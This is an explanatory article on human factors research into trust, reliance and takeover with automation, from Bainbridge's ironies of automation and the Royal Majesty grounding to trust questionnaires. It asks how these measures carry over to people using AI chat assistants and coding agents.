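# Human factors measures of trust, reliance and handoff as tests of AI assistants

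## How human factors research studies people working with automation

Human factors is the study of how people work with machines and how to design machines, jobs and training to suit people. Much of the field concerns automation, meaning machines or programs that do all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. For decades, researchers have measured how much pilots, plant operators and drivers trust automation, how readily they accept its output, whether they notice when it fails, and how well they take the work back. People who use AI assistants now face many of the same situations, usually without training, and it is an open question whether the old measures still work.

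### From doing a task to supervising it

A driver without cruise control holds the car's speed with the accelerator. With cruise control on, the driver picks a speed, watches whether the car holds it, and brakes when a lorry pulls out. Researchers call this supervisory control. A person sets the goal, a machine does the moment-to-moment work, and the person watches and steps in when necessary. Operators of refineries and power stations also work this way, as do airline pilots for most of a flight.

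Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) argue in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation changes what people do as well as taking some of it away. In aviation, Casner and Hutchins (2019) recount that automation fundamentally changed the job of flying and introduced distractions that sometimes strained pilots' attention.

The classic account of the problems automation causes for operators is a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. *Ironies of Automation* describes an engineer who sees the operator as inefficient and unreliable, and so automates everything possible. The operator is left with whatever the engineer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary set of tasks that nobody may have thought much about. These tasks are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

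An operator who takes over from automation needs manual skill, which fades without practice. An experienced plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and leaves it swinging around the target. After months of watching the automation, an expert may have become a novice again. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too. The operator also needs a current picture of what the process is doing and is about to do, which takes time to build. Operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before taking control to build it, but someone who has to step in quickly doesn't have that time. A takeover calls for more skill than ordinary running because it usually happens when something has already gone wrong.

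Monitoring automation is also hard. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can alert the operator instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. A worse difficulty is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person can, and then asks a person to check those decisions. The operator cannot redo the computer's work in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, without a sure standard for what is acceptable.

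The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get so little practice on the job.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by scattered studies, and parts of it were forecasts. For instance, Bainbridge reported a concern that the former manual operators monitoring the automated plants of the time had skills that a later generation would never acquire. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review based on case studies from three fields, concluded that the technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

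### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The grounding of the passenger ship Royal Majesty illustrates most of this. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) set out the facts in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. An autopilot steered it along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. Within the hour, the cable to the GPS antenna came away from its connector. The receiver then switched, as designed, to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position from its speed and heading with no correction for wind or current. The receiver chirped for one second and showed the letters SOL and DR on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. It also flagged its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed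 it to read that flag. The autopilot therefore kept steering by the estimate, and the map display kept showing the ship on its track. At 22:25 the next evening, the ship ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, some 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. Repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The ship had several safeguards, and each failed for a different reason. The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS, so the plot could not reveal a GPS error. The autopilot had an alarm for bad position data, which sounded if the GPS position differed from the autopilot's own dead reckoning by more than 200 metres. But by then the GPS was also dead reckoning from the same speed and compass readings, so the two positions matched and the alarm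 did not sound. The depth alarm was set to zero, the setting for harbours. At its usual setting of 3 metres, it would probably have sounded several times before the grounding.

The crew also missed signs that the ship was off course. The chief officer saw a radar target about where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes and assumed it was that buoy. It was probably a different one, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights that should not have been visible from the traffic lanes, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action.

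Bainbridge had described the weakness of tasks like the hourly plotting twelve years earlier, in a 1983 paper. Making operators keep a log is a standard way to hold their attention, Bainbridge wrote, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The autopilot's manufacturer also warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly.

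Accounts differ on how long the error lasted. The NTSB says the crew missed it for more than 34 hours, which is about the length of the voyage from the pier to the shoal. The ship's log first records a loss of satellite data at 12:52, and counting from then gives roughly 33 and a half hours. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely used review, gives 24 hours, which the accident report does not support.

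### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The NTSB listed the watch officers' "overreliance" on the automated bridge first among the probable causes. The idea is part of a standard scheme from *Humans and Automation* (1997), in which Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people deal with automation into four categories.

Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off, as when a driver turns on cruise control on an empty motorway and turns it off in heavy traffic. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people fail to monitor it or let it bias their decisions. For example, a driver might follow the satnav past a "road closed" sign. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help. False alarms are a common cause, as when a smoke alarm goes off whenever someone makes toast and the owner eventually takes out the battery. Designers and managers abuse automation when they automate a function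 without due regard for how the change will affect the people who work with it, so that the human job becomes a by-product. A supermarket comes close to this when it replaces its cashiers with eight self-checkout machines and leaves one employee to deal with every error.

The officers of the Royal Majesty misused their automation in this sense. But the NTSB also blamed the cruise line's inadequate training and faults in the system's design and operating procedures. The autopilot's manufacturer sold classroom and simulator courses, but the cruise line had bought none. These failures are much closer to abuse, which Parasuraman and Riley note can lead operators to misuse or disuse automation. Researchers who measure only what the operator did will tend to attribute the whole failure to the operator.

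Newer work mostly uses the terms overreliance and underreliance instead of misuse and disuse. This avoids confusion in discussions of AI, where "misuse" now usually means using a system to do harm. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army, summarized earlier research as showing that operators often overrely on automation and often underrely on it. A measure of how much people rely on a machine is therefore hard to interpret without knowing when the machine was right. Overreliance was also a concern in the rail industry while standards for new train-control automation were still under discussion. At the request of the US rail regulator, Sheridan, Gamst and Harvey (1999), in *"Reliance" and "Distraction" Effects in PTC Automation*, examined whether locomotive crews might come to depend on this automation too heavily.

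### Types and levels of automation

The mistakes a person can make depend on which part of the job is automated. An older and very influential scheme, by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, ranked automation on a single ten-step scale. In 2000, Sheridan, Parasuraman and Wickens published a model that separates four types of work a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. The level of automation for each type can range from fully manual to fully automatic.

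Driving offers an example of each type. A reversing camera acquires information. A navigation app analyses information when it predicts an arrival time from the traffic, and makes a choice when it picks a route. Cruise control carries out an action. The app can also illustrate the levels. It might list several routes and leave the choice to the driver, or propose one and wait for a tap. It might switch to a faster route unless the driver objects within ten seconds, or switch without notice. Depending on the level, the driver compares routes, approves one, can veto a change, or finds out about it afterwards. On the Royal Majesty, the officers had programmed the route, and the machines did nearly everything else, from fixing the position to moving the rudder.

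The model describes systems well, but it is less clear that it predicts how people will behave with them. In a reply to a commentary by David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of this kind may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that their predictions can fail to match real workplaces. They want the field to move away from constrained, artificial experiments. Their criticism also applies to many of the measures, because much of the evidence for them comes from simplified laboratory tasks.

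### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Researchers distinguish trusting a machine from relying on it, although the two mean nearly the same thing in everyday speech. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves that person vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does, such as leaving the autopilot engaged or accepting the figure on the screen.

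Some researchers define trust as a willingness to put oneself at risk, and others as the state of being at risk. Lee and See use a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They treat trust as an attitude, which "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". An operator may trust the automation and still not use it because there is no time to switch it on or because setting it up is too much trouble. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance, and a person with no alternative will rely on a machine they distrust.

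The evidence from the Royal Majesty also shows the officers' reliance directly, while their trust has to be inferred. They plotted GPS positions on the chart every hour and left the radar on short range while the lookouts reported lights. The NTSB said only that, after three and a half years of good service from the GPS, the officers may have believed they no longer needed a second source of position.

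People's accounts of their own checking can be just as uncertain. The chief officer testified that at 17:00 and 18:00 he had compared the GPS with Loran-C, an independent radio system that used stations on land, and found the two about a mile apart. Yet by 19:20 the ship was apparently passing the wrong buoy, far to the west of its track, and after the grounding the Loran-C showed the true position. Investigators found no evidence that the Loran-C had malfunctioned on the way. They concluded that nobody had been making deliberate cross-checks, though an interview alone would have suggested otherwise.

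### Four questions to ask of any measure

Researchers may record questionnaire answers, clicks on "accept", gaze direction or time in seconds, so findings about "trust" may be based on quite different measurements.

Human factors researchers compare a person's trust and behavior with what the machine can do and what the situation requires. To assess calibration, the match between a person's trust and the machine's actual abilities, they have to measure the machine as well as the person. Complacency means checking less often than the failure rate and the stakes call for, so researchers have to work out how often would have been enough. A driver's takeover time, the delay between a call to take control and the first deliberate input, is of little use unless researchers also know how much time the situation allowed.

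When a measure has a long record with older automation, researchers can compare new results with earlier ones. They can also use the record to identify weak measures, such as those that fail to predict what people do outside the laboratory.

A chat assistant uses a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text, to answer a person's questions or draft text in conversation. An AI agent uses the same kind of model to take a series of actions, such as editing files or using websites, while a person sets the goal and may approve some of the steps. The person watching an agent is in recognisably the same position as Bainbridge's operator, and *AI and the ironies of automation*, an essay on the automation of office work, interprets the 1983 paper that way. Someone reading a chat assistant's answer is closer to a person taking advice. The comparison is harder to make in both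 cases. The Royal Majesty had one true position, which a working receiver on board could have supplied, whereas somebody first has to decide what counts as an error in a long written answer or a finished piece of software.

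## How users of AI assistants differ from operators of aircraft and plants

Researchers who measure how well a pilot watches an autopilot know what training the pilot has had, what the autopilot is for and roughly how long the pilot has to react. They also know that the pilot is on board. Almost none of this holds for someone who asks a chat assistant about a rash or a spreadsheet formula. The table lists the main differences and, for each, the assumption behind the older measures that no longer holds.

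| | Operators of aircraft and plants | Users of AI assistants | What researchers can no longer assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A licence for a particular machine, with regular tests | Anyone with an account | Users know the machine's limits |
| Scope | A set list of tasks | Almost anything people can put into words | One reliability figure describes the machine |
| Stability | Operators have to learn each design change | New models and default settings within months | Earlier experience and earlier results still apply |
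| Time | Sometimes seconds | Usually as long as the user likes | A fast response is a good one |
| Choice | The machine comes with the job | Users can stay away or give up | People who distrust the machine appear in the data |
| Stakes | The operator often shares the danger | Harm often comes later or to someone else | Users are at risk and find out about errors |
| Records | Investigators can reconstruct failures | Conversations are mostly private | Researchers can find out what went wrong |

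### Training and licensing

In the United States, a pilot normally needs a type rating, a qualification for that particular type of aircraft, to captain a jet or other large aeroplane (*§ 61.31 Type rating requirements, additional training, and authorization requirements*, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations). Pilots also need extra instruction, and an instructor's signature in their logbook, to fly various smaller aircraft, such as aeroplanes with a tailwheel. Even aircraft with simplified controls, which are easier to fly, require training on the specific model.

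Pilots then have to stay in practice. Under eCFR's *§ 61.57 Recent flight experience*, a pilot who carries passengers must have made three takeoffs and three landings in the previous 90 days. According to LegalFix's reprint of the airline rule, *§ 121.441*, airline captains need a proficiency check every 12 months in the type they fly, with a further requirement every six months. Another rule in the eCFR requires pilots who may use an autopilot in place of a second pilot to show that they can fly competently on instruments with and without it. That check provides a baseline for the pilot's unaided skill, and hardly any users of AI assistants have such a baseline.

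Reactor operators work under tighter conditions. The eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses* limits a licence to one plant and the controls it names, and the licence expires after six years or when the operator leaves the company. To stay active at a power reactor, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming work. Operators take a medical examination every two years and an operating test every year. In the standard training programme, they also rehearse failures, such as loss of coolant every year and the malfunction of an automatic control system every two years. They can do much of this on a simulator. The strictest kind, which the eCFR calls plant-referenced, models the control room of one plant.

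People don't need a license to use an AI assistant. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), more than a billion people use ChatGPT, and people over 35 have sent a growing share of the messages in almost every country during the past year. In *Quantifying Calibration*, a plan for an experiment on trust, Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) write that pilots and industrial operators learn in training what their systems can and cannot do, while members of the public often don't know, sometimes with deadly consequences.

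A trust score means something different for an AI user than for a pilot. A licensed pilot who trusts an autopilot beyond its limits has departed from their training. An AI user with the same score may have judged badly or may never have had information about the assistant's limits, and researchers cannot tell which from the score alone.

### Expertise among users of coding agents

Users of AI assistants differ in skill, and some of the most detailed evidence comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's agent, Claude Code, by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the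 agent more often than it corrected them. An accountant who had never used Python could rate as an expert by telling the agent exactly which accounting rules a program had to enforce.

Under the strictest measure, a session was successful only if the model judged that the person had achieved their aim and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices met this standard in 15% of sessions and everyone from intermediate level upwards in 28 to 33%, after adjustment for differences such as the kind of work and its estimated value. Most of the gain therefore came from reaching intermediate level. Success was rarer for everyone in sessions that ran into trouble, but the relative gap was wider, with novices meeting the standard in 4% of them and experts in 15%. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice.

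Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%.

This scale mostly measures how well the user knows the subject, whereas a type rating certifies that a pilot knows the machine. The scale's ratings are also somewhat circular, because a model rated both the user's expertise and the session's outcome from the same transcript. A user who catches the agent's mistakes looks more expert, and a session that goes badly may make its user look like a novice. The requirement for hard evidence reduces this problem but does not remove it.

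Users' familiarity with an AI assistant is separate from their expertise in the task. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code for longer approved fewer actions one by one but interrupted the agent more often. Researchers can sort pilots by licence and flying hours before an experiment begins, but for AI users they need at least two measures, one of familiarity with the tool and one of expertise in the task. They have to reassess expertise for each task, since a senior engineer is a beginner in a programming language they have never used.

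### Any task, on a machine that keeps changing

The standard programme for reactor operators lists 27 control operations and plant events to practise, where they apply to the plant, but no such list could exist for a chat assistant. OpenAI found that people are more than twice as likely at work as outside it to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something, such as a document or an analysis. Outside work, they mostly ask it for information. Even a coding agent is used for many kinds of work. Anthropic sorted Claude Code sessions into nine kinds, and by April 2026 about a fifth of the sessions consisted of writing documents or analysing data.

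Goroza and colleagues planned an experiment that shows how much a bounded task helps the researcher. Participants sort shapes on a conveyor belt alongside a robot, Otto, and decide from moment to moment how much of the work to hand over. Otto never misplaces a shape, but it is slow, and can sort only 20%, 50% or 80% of the shapes in time, depending on the round. The experimenters know this percentage, so they can compare it with how much each participant trusts Otto and hands over to it. Nobody could supply an equivalent percentage for an assistant that someone uses in one afternoon to check a contract, plan a week's meals and write a speech.

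People can trust some of a machine's functions and modes more than others, and Lee and See use the term functional specificity for how far a person's trust distinguishes between them. An autopilot has a fixed set of modes, so a researcher can ask about trust in each one. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, warn that the versatility of language models can create an illusion of universal competence, which hides weaknesses in particular fields. They also point out that earlier research on overreliance mostly dealt with fields that have clear standards, while people now ask AI assistants for life advice and ethical judgements, where there may be no single correct answer.

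AI assistants also change more often than aircraft or plants. Type ratings are practical only because aircraft of one type stay much the same for years. Plants change, but the standard programme for reactor operators requires them to know about changes to the design and procedures.

Users of AI assistants get new versions without any training. In February 2026, Claude Code's default settings still required users to approve each action. Anthropic has since changed the default on several plans to a mode that lets the agent work longer without stopping (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Users can change it back, but those who don't now have a different supervisory job from the one they learned.

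Results are hard to compare over time because the users, their work and the models can all change between measurements. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months. Better models, different users or different projects could explain the drop. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, in the middle of that period. If a researcher measures trust in the autumn and again in the spring, any difference could have the same causes.

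### Deadlines, choice and danger

Some operators have very little time to respond. Lee and See cite the case of an Airbus whose pilots did not take manual control even as the autopilot crashed the plane. In such an emergency, a slow response is clearly a failure.

A chat assistant's answer stays on the screen until somebody reads it, and so, usually, does a question from an agent that has stopped to ask one. A slow response therefore no longer shows poor supervision, because a user who takes twenty minutes to reply may be checking the agent's work or may be away from the screen. A user who replies quickly may not have read anything.

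This difference has exceptions on both sides. The officers of the Royal Majesty had more than a day to notice that their GPS had failed. Users of AI agents can also face deadlines, such as having to step in before an agent emails a customer. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface for developers appeared irreversible. It had a model classify nearly a million separate actions, without access to everything that customers had built around them. The figure is also an average, and a small share of actions could still do most of the harm.

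Users of AI assistants also have more choice than operators about whether to use the tool. Lee and See mention paper-mill workers who rejected automated controllers, but those workers still had to run the mill, so a researcher on site could see them doing it by hand. Someone who distrusts ChatGPT can just not open it, and the company's logs won't record that distrust. Log data will therefore tend to miss underreliance. Users can also quit halfway through a task, whereas a pilot cannot abandon a flight. In the Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else.

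Employees often have less choice, since an employer may select the assistant and its settings. OpenAI's published data on ChatGPT come from accounts that individuals generally manage themselves, so the data largely exclude these employees.

An AI assistant's mistake often harms someone other than its user, whereas the officers who ran the Royal Majesty aground were aboard the ship themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a doctor who follows an incorrect AI diagnosis, which harms the patient. Other harms develop over years. The same doctor may lose the ability to diagnose without help, and no single decision would show the loss.

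Lee and See's definition of trust includes vulnerability, so it fits awkwardly when a user passes the risk on to a patient or client, and better when people use an assistant to diagnose themselves. People adjust their trust by seeing how things turn out, so delayed outcomes are also a problem. Ibrahim and colleagues describe lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations to nonexistent cases and later learned of the error. A user whose assistant gives mediocre career advice probably never will, in which case a researcher who expects trust to fall after an error will see no change.

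### Records of what went wrong

The NTSB could reconstruct the Royal Majesty's voyage in detail, and it published the result. Reactor operators' lectures have to cover subjects where exam results and the plant's operating experience show a weakness, so later training addresses past problems.

AI companies hold far more detailed records of ordinary use than most field researchers have had, but outsiders can rarely see them. The companies' own view is limited too. Anthropic says that, for privacy reasons, its researchers cannot read the conversations themselves and rely on a model to classify them. When customers build their own agents on Anthropic's models, the company sees individual actions but cannot reliably join them into whole sessions.

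The public substitute is a collection of known failures. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models review 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, and counted a case as overreliance only if all three agreed that people had relied on an AI system without adequate checking. Reported cases of overreliance rose as AI spread, and their share of all incidents remained substantial throughout the decade to 2025. These figures cover AI of every kind, not just assistants. They also cannot be used to estimate how often people rely on an assistant wrongly, because nobody knows how many uses went well or how many mistakes went unnoticed or unreported.

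### The case that the two groups are converging

Most of these contrasts fit a person asking a chat assistant a question better than a developer who supervises agents all day. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use coding agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes, then asked them to draw how they had supervised the work. They started from Thomas Sheridan's account of supervisory control, in which a person plans, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result.

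Sheridan's five stages mapped onto what the developers did, though Park and colleagues ended up with seven: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing things by hand and updating guidance for reuse. Sheridan's supervisor teaches the machine before it starts, while the developers generally taught the agent after reviewing its work. This may be because a coding agent chooses its own methods, so the developer learns only afterwards what instructions it needed. The resemblance to operators is real, but the study may overstate it, because the researchers showed participants Sheridan's scheme before they drew their own, though participants were told they need not follow it.

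Agents also run for longer than they used to. In early 2026, half of Claude Code's turns (the stretches of work between stops) lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th-percentile length had nearly doubled in three months, to more than 45 minutes. Anthropic's announcement of the new default describes leaving agents running for hours on large tasks. A user who does this has the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described in operators.

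These developers still lack an operator's training. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes their oversight as ad hoc, evolving practices that range from configuring the agent to checking its results. A reactor operator regularly reviews written emergency procedures. The developers' work is becoming like an operator's faster than their training is, so a measure based on the work, such as how often someone checks, may transfer to AI assistants sooner than one that assumes a trained person.

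Goroza and colleagues planned to recruit about 100 Americans through Prolific, a website that supplies volunteers for studies, and none would need a licence to work with Otto. The older research was not only about professionals either. Lee and See's evidence that trust is a meaningful idea came from laboratory experiments as well as from workplaces such as paper mills. Someone running a simulated plant in a laboratory has no passengers to protect and cannot be hurt by the machine. Psychologists often recruit students for experiments, and where the trust researchers did so, their participants had more in common with today's AI users than with working operators.

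Laboratory measures may be reusable even though users of AI assistants hold no licence, because the experiments depended less on trained participants than on a fixed task and a machine whose failure rate the experimenters had set. A researcher can recreate both with an AI assistant by choosing the questions and planting errors in the answers. This is much harder with people's own conversations, where the user picks the task and nobody has checked the answers.

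## Questionnaires about trust

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. People use a machine, watch it or read a description of it, and then rate statements such as "I am confident in the system" on a numbered scale. The researcher averages the ratings into a score. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications that measure trust in AI use questionnaires. It also argues that a study that records only behaviour has not measured trust, because trust is an attitude.

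### The Jian scale

The questionnaire that researchers use most often, first with automation and now with AI, has 12 statements. Researchers usually cite a 2000 journal article by Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury, but *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a report for the US Air Force, had already described the work. Jian and her colleagues objected that earlier questionnaires came from researchers' theories, some of which concerned trust between romantic partners. They wanted to start from the words that people connect with trust.

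Seven graduate students of linguistics or English wrote descriptions of trust and distrust and sorted a long list of words, which left 96 that seemed relevant. Another 120 students rated how closely each word related to trust or to distrust. Some had to think of trust between people, some of trust in automated systems and some of trust in general. Another 30 students rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs among 30 of the words, including "love" and "sneaky". Jian and colleagues grouped the words that people found similar and wrote the 12 statements from those groups, without having anyone rate an actual machine.

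An expert review in *Trust in Automation* (2025), part of the HRI Scale Database of questionnaires for research on robots, also notes that the students had judged single words, whereas the finished scale consists of statements. It is unclear whether anybody tested those statements.

Five statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven express trust, such as "The system is reliable". People rate each from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). To get a single score, researchers reverse the five distrust ratings, so that a 1 becomes a 7, and average all 12. Others skip the reversal and report separate averages for trust and distrust.

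The single score treats trust and distrust as opposites. Jian and colleagues concluded that they are opposites because, for automated systems, people's ratings of how words relate to trust and to distrust correlated at −0.95. Words that some people linked to trust, such as "reliability", were also words that other people saw as the reverse of distrust. This is good evidence about what the words mean, but weak evidence that a person who trusts a particular machine more will also distrust it less.

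Later researchers checked this with factor analysis, a statistical method for working out how many separate attitudes would explain a pattern of answers. Scharowski and colleagues asked 1,485 people to rate AI systems and found that a single attitude fitted the answers badly. Two attitudes, trust and distrust, fitted better, though not well on every test. On one measure of error, which they wanted to be below 0.06, the result was 0.157 for one attitude and 0.103 for two. Trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, so they were clearly related but not exact opposites.

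Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise strongly against the single score. They acknowledge that the second factor may instead appear because people misread or skip over negatively worded statements. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two factors but still used the single score, because answers to the 12 statements agreed closely with one another.

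For AI assistants, separate scores for trust and distrust seem better than a single score. Suppose one user relies on a chatbot for drafting letters but has caught it inventing references, and averages 6 on the trust statements and 5 on the distrust statements. Another has barely used it and averages 3.5 and 1.5. Both get a single score of 4.75, although the first knows much more about the chatbot.

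The scale also skews people's ratings upwards, as Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*. A score of 5 out of 7 is therefore poor evidence that people are fairly trusting. Comparing two groups' scores is safer if the bias is about the same in both.

### The pasteurisation-plant experiments

The best-known evidence that trust ratings are related to behaviour predates the Jian scale and comes from the 1990s, when Bonnie Muir, John Lee and Neville Moray had volunteers run a simulated pasteurisation plant. The volunteers could operate equipment such as a pump automatically or by hand, and regularly rated how much they trusted the automation. Muir and Moray treated trust as a sum of six components, which Jian and colleagues list as predictability, dependability, faith, competence, responsibility and reliability.

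Muir and Moray reported in 1996 that people based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even when the plant's output did not suffer. People used automation they trusted and watched it less, and they ran the plant by hand when they distrusted the automation. Distrust of one function spread to other functions of the same component, but not to a separate component.

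Lee and Moray also asked people to rate their confidence in their ability to control the plant by hand. In a 1994 paper they reported that people generally used the automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and took manual control when the reverse was true. For example, someone who rates the automation 7 out of 10 and themselves 9 will tend to run the pump by hand, while someone who rates the automation 5 and themselves 3 will tend to leave it on automatic. A researcher who had only the trust ratings would expect the first person to be the one who uses the automation.

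People often consult AI assistants on subjects they know little about. A user who asks about an unfamiliar tax rule may have only modest trust in the answer but follow it anyway because they have no better idea. Researchers who give AI users a trust questionnaire should therefore also ask, for each kind of task, how well the users could do it alone.

The plant was also an unusually good setting for observing how trust affects behaviour, because people could switch modes whenever they liked and soon saw the results.

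### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe resolution and specificity in addition to calibration, which is the overall match between trust and a machine's abilities. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of ability. It is poor when a large difference in ability produces only a small difference in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular parts of a machine or particular moments. Functional specificity concerns the parts, as when someone trusts one autopilot mode more than another. Temporal specificity is high when trust follows a machine's ability from moment to moment and low when trust reflects only long-term changes.

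A person can have the right amount of trust on average and still have poor resolution. In this invented example, a user estimates how often an assistant is right on four kinds of task, and a researcher has measured the actual rates.

| Task | Assistant is right | User's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a document | 95% | 72% | −23 |
| Writing spreadsheet formulas | 85% | 71% | −14 |
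| Recalling historical dates | 65% | 69% | +4 |
| Citing court cases | 35% | 68% | +33 |
| Average | 70% | 70% | 0 |

Averaged over the four tasks, the user's trust exactly matches the assistant's accuracy, but accuracy varies by 60 percentage points between tasks and trust by only 4. If the user checks only the kinds of answer they expect to be wrong more often than right, they will check nothing and will accept every citation, though 65% are bad. They might also waste time redoing summaries that were nearly always fine.

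A questionnaire about "the system" produces one score for everything the assistant does, so it cannot reveal this problem. Scores on the Jian scale are also hard to interpret, because nobody knows what percentage of correct answers would justify a 5 out of 7. Asking people to estimate the assistant's accuracy on each task avoids both problems, but the results can't be compared with decades of earlier scores.

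Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 experiments that tried to improve trust calibration, and found three main ways of measuring it. Most often, researchers compared people's trust ratings for a more reliable system and a less reliable one, and took a higher rating for the more reliable system as a sign of calibration. Wischnewski and colleagues object that this measure is only relative, since people could rank the two systems correctly and still overtrust both.

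Other researchers correlated trust with reliability. The user in the table shows the weakness of that method too. Their estimates rise and fall in the same order as the true figures, so the correlation is about 0.97. The slope is a better statistic here, because it shows that the user's trust rises by only about 0.07 points for each additional percentage point of accuracy.

In the third approach, researchers work out how much a person should rely on the machine and measure how far the person's actual reliance differs from that amount. Wischnewski and colleagues describe a study in which people searched images for dangerous vehicles and could hand some of them to an automated aid. Given the aid's reliability and the rewards for speed and accuracy, the experimenters could define handing over 18 images as too many and 10 as too few. Only 18 of the 96 papers included a measure of this kind. This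 approach is the most informative of the three, but it measures reliance rather than trust, and people may hand work over because they are busy or bored. None of the papers reported a field experiment.

### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

Even a user whose trust is perfectly calibrated has to consider the stakes when deciding whether to check an answer. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time, the user knows this, and checking takes two minutes and always reveals a mistake. Checking is then worthwhile only if a mistake would be worse than losing 40 minutes. With the same trust in both cases, a user can sensibly skip the check for a pub quiz but should make it for a drug dose.

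Designers can also bring people's trust to the right level without helping them judge the system. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that a good reputation or a human-like manner can raise trust without making a system any more reliable. If people undertrust an assistant, a friendlier voice might raise their average trust to the correct level without teaching them where the assistant fails, and the same voice would raise trust in an unreliable assistant just as much.

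Scharowski and colleagues add that researchers have paid too little attention to distrust. They cite an estimate that only 6% of papers on people's interaction with AI measure and report it. They argue that chatbot users may do best with high trust and high distrust at once, each applied to the right tasks. This reasonably describes someone who lets a chatbot write verse but looks up every reference it gives. A researcher who treated distrust as a fault to remove would make this user worse off.

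### Trust scales and AI assistants

McGrath and colleagues mention a review that counted 30 scales for trust in technology, besides many single questions that researchers wrote for individual studies. Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance (what a machine does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it), and scales differ in which of these they cover. Moritz Körber's scale of 19 statements, which the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) reproduces, includes "The developers are trustworthy". *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) used a five-part scale by Madsen and Gregor, which covers how understandable, competent and reliable the system seems, as well as personal attachment and faith.

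Some statements in older trust questionnaires fit AI assistants better than the machines they were written for. Asking whether a system is deceptive makes more sense for a chatbot that can argue fluently for a false claim than for a pump. Other statements become ambiguous, because a user who rates "the system" may be thinking of the model, the app or the company behind it.

Scharowski and colleagues ran the largest test of the Jian scale with AI. They replaced "the system" with "the AI" and showed each participant two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One system worked well and the other failed. The good chatbot answered very easy questions correctly, saying for example that a mouse is smaller than an elephant. The bad one said that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. The good chatbot averaged 4.57 for trust and 2.31 for distrust, and the bad one 2.00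 and 4.81.

The scale therefore registers failures that people notice unaided, such as a brown sky, but the mistakes that do harm are the ones a user cannot recognise. A chatbot that invented plausible court cases would presumably have scored about as well as one that cited real ones. The scores measure how trustworthy a system seemed, so they describe users' trust but don't show whether the system was reliable.

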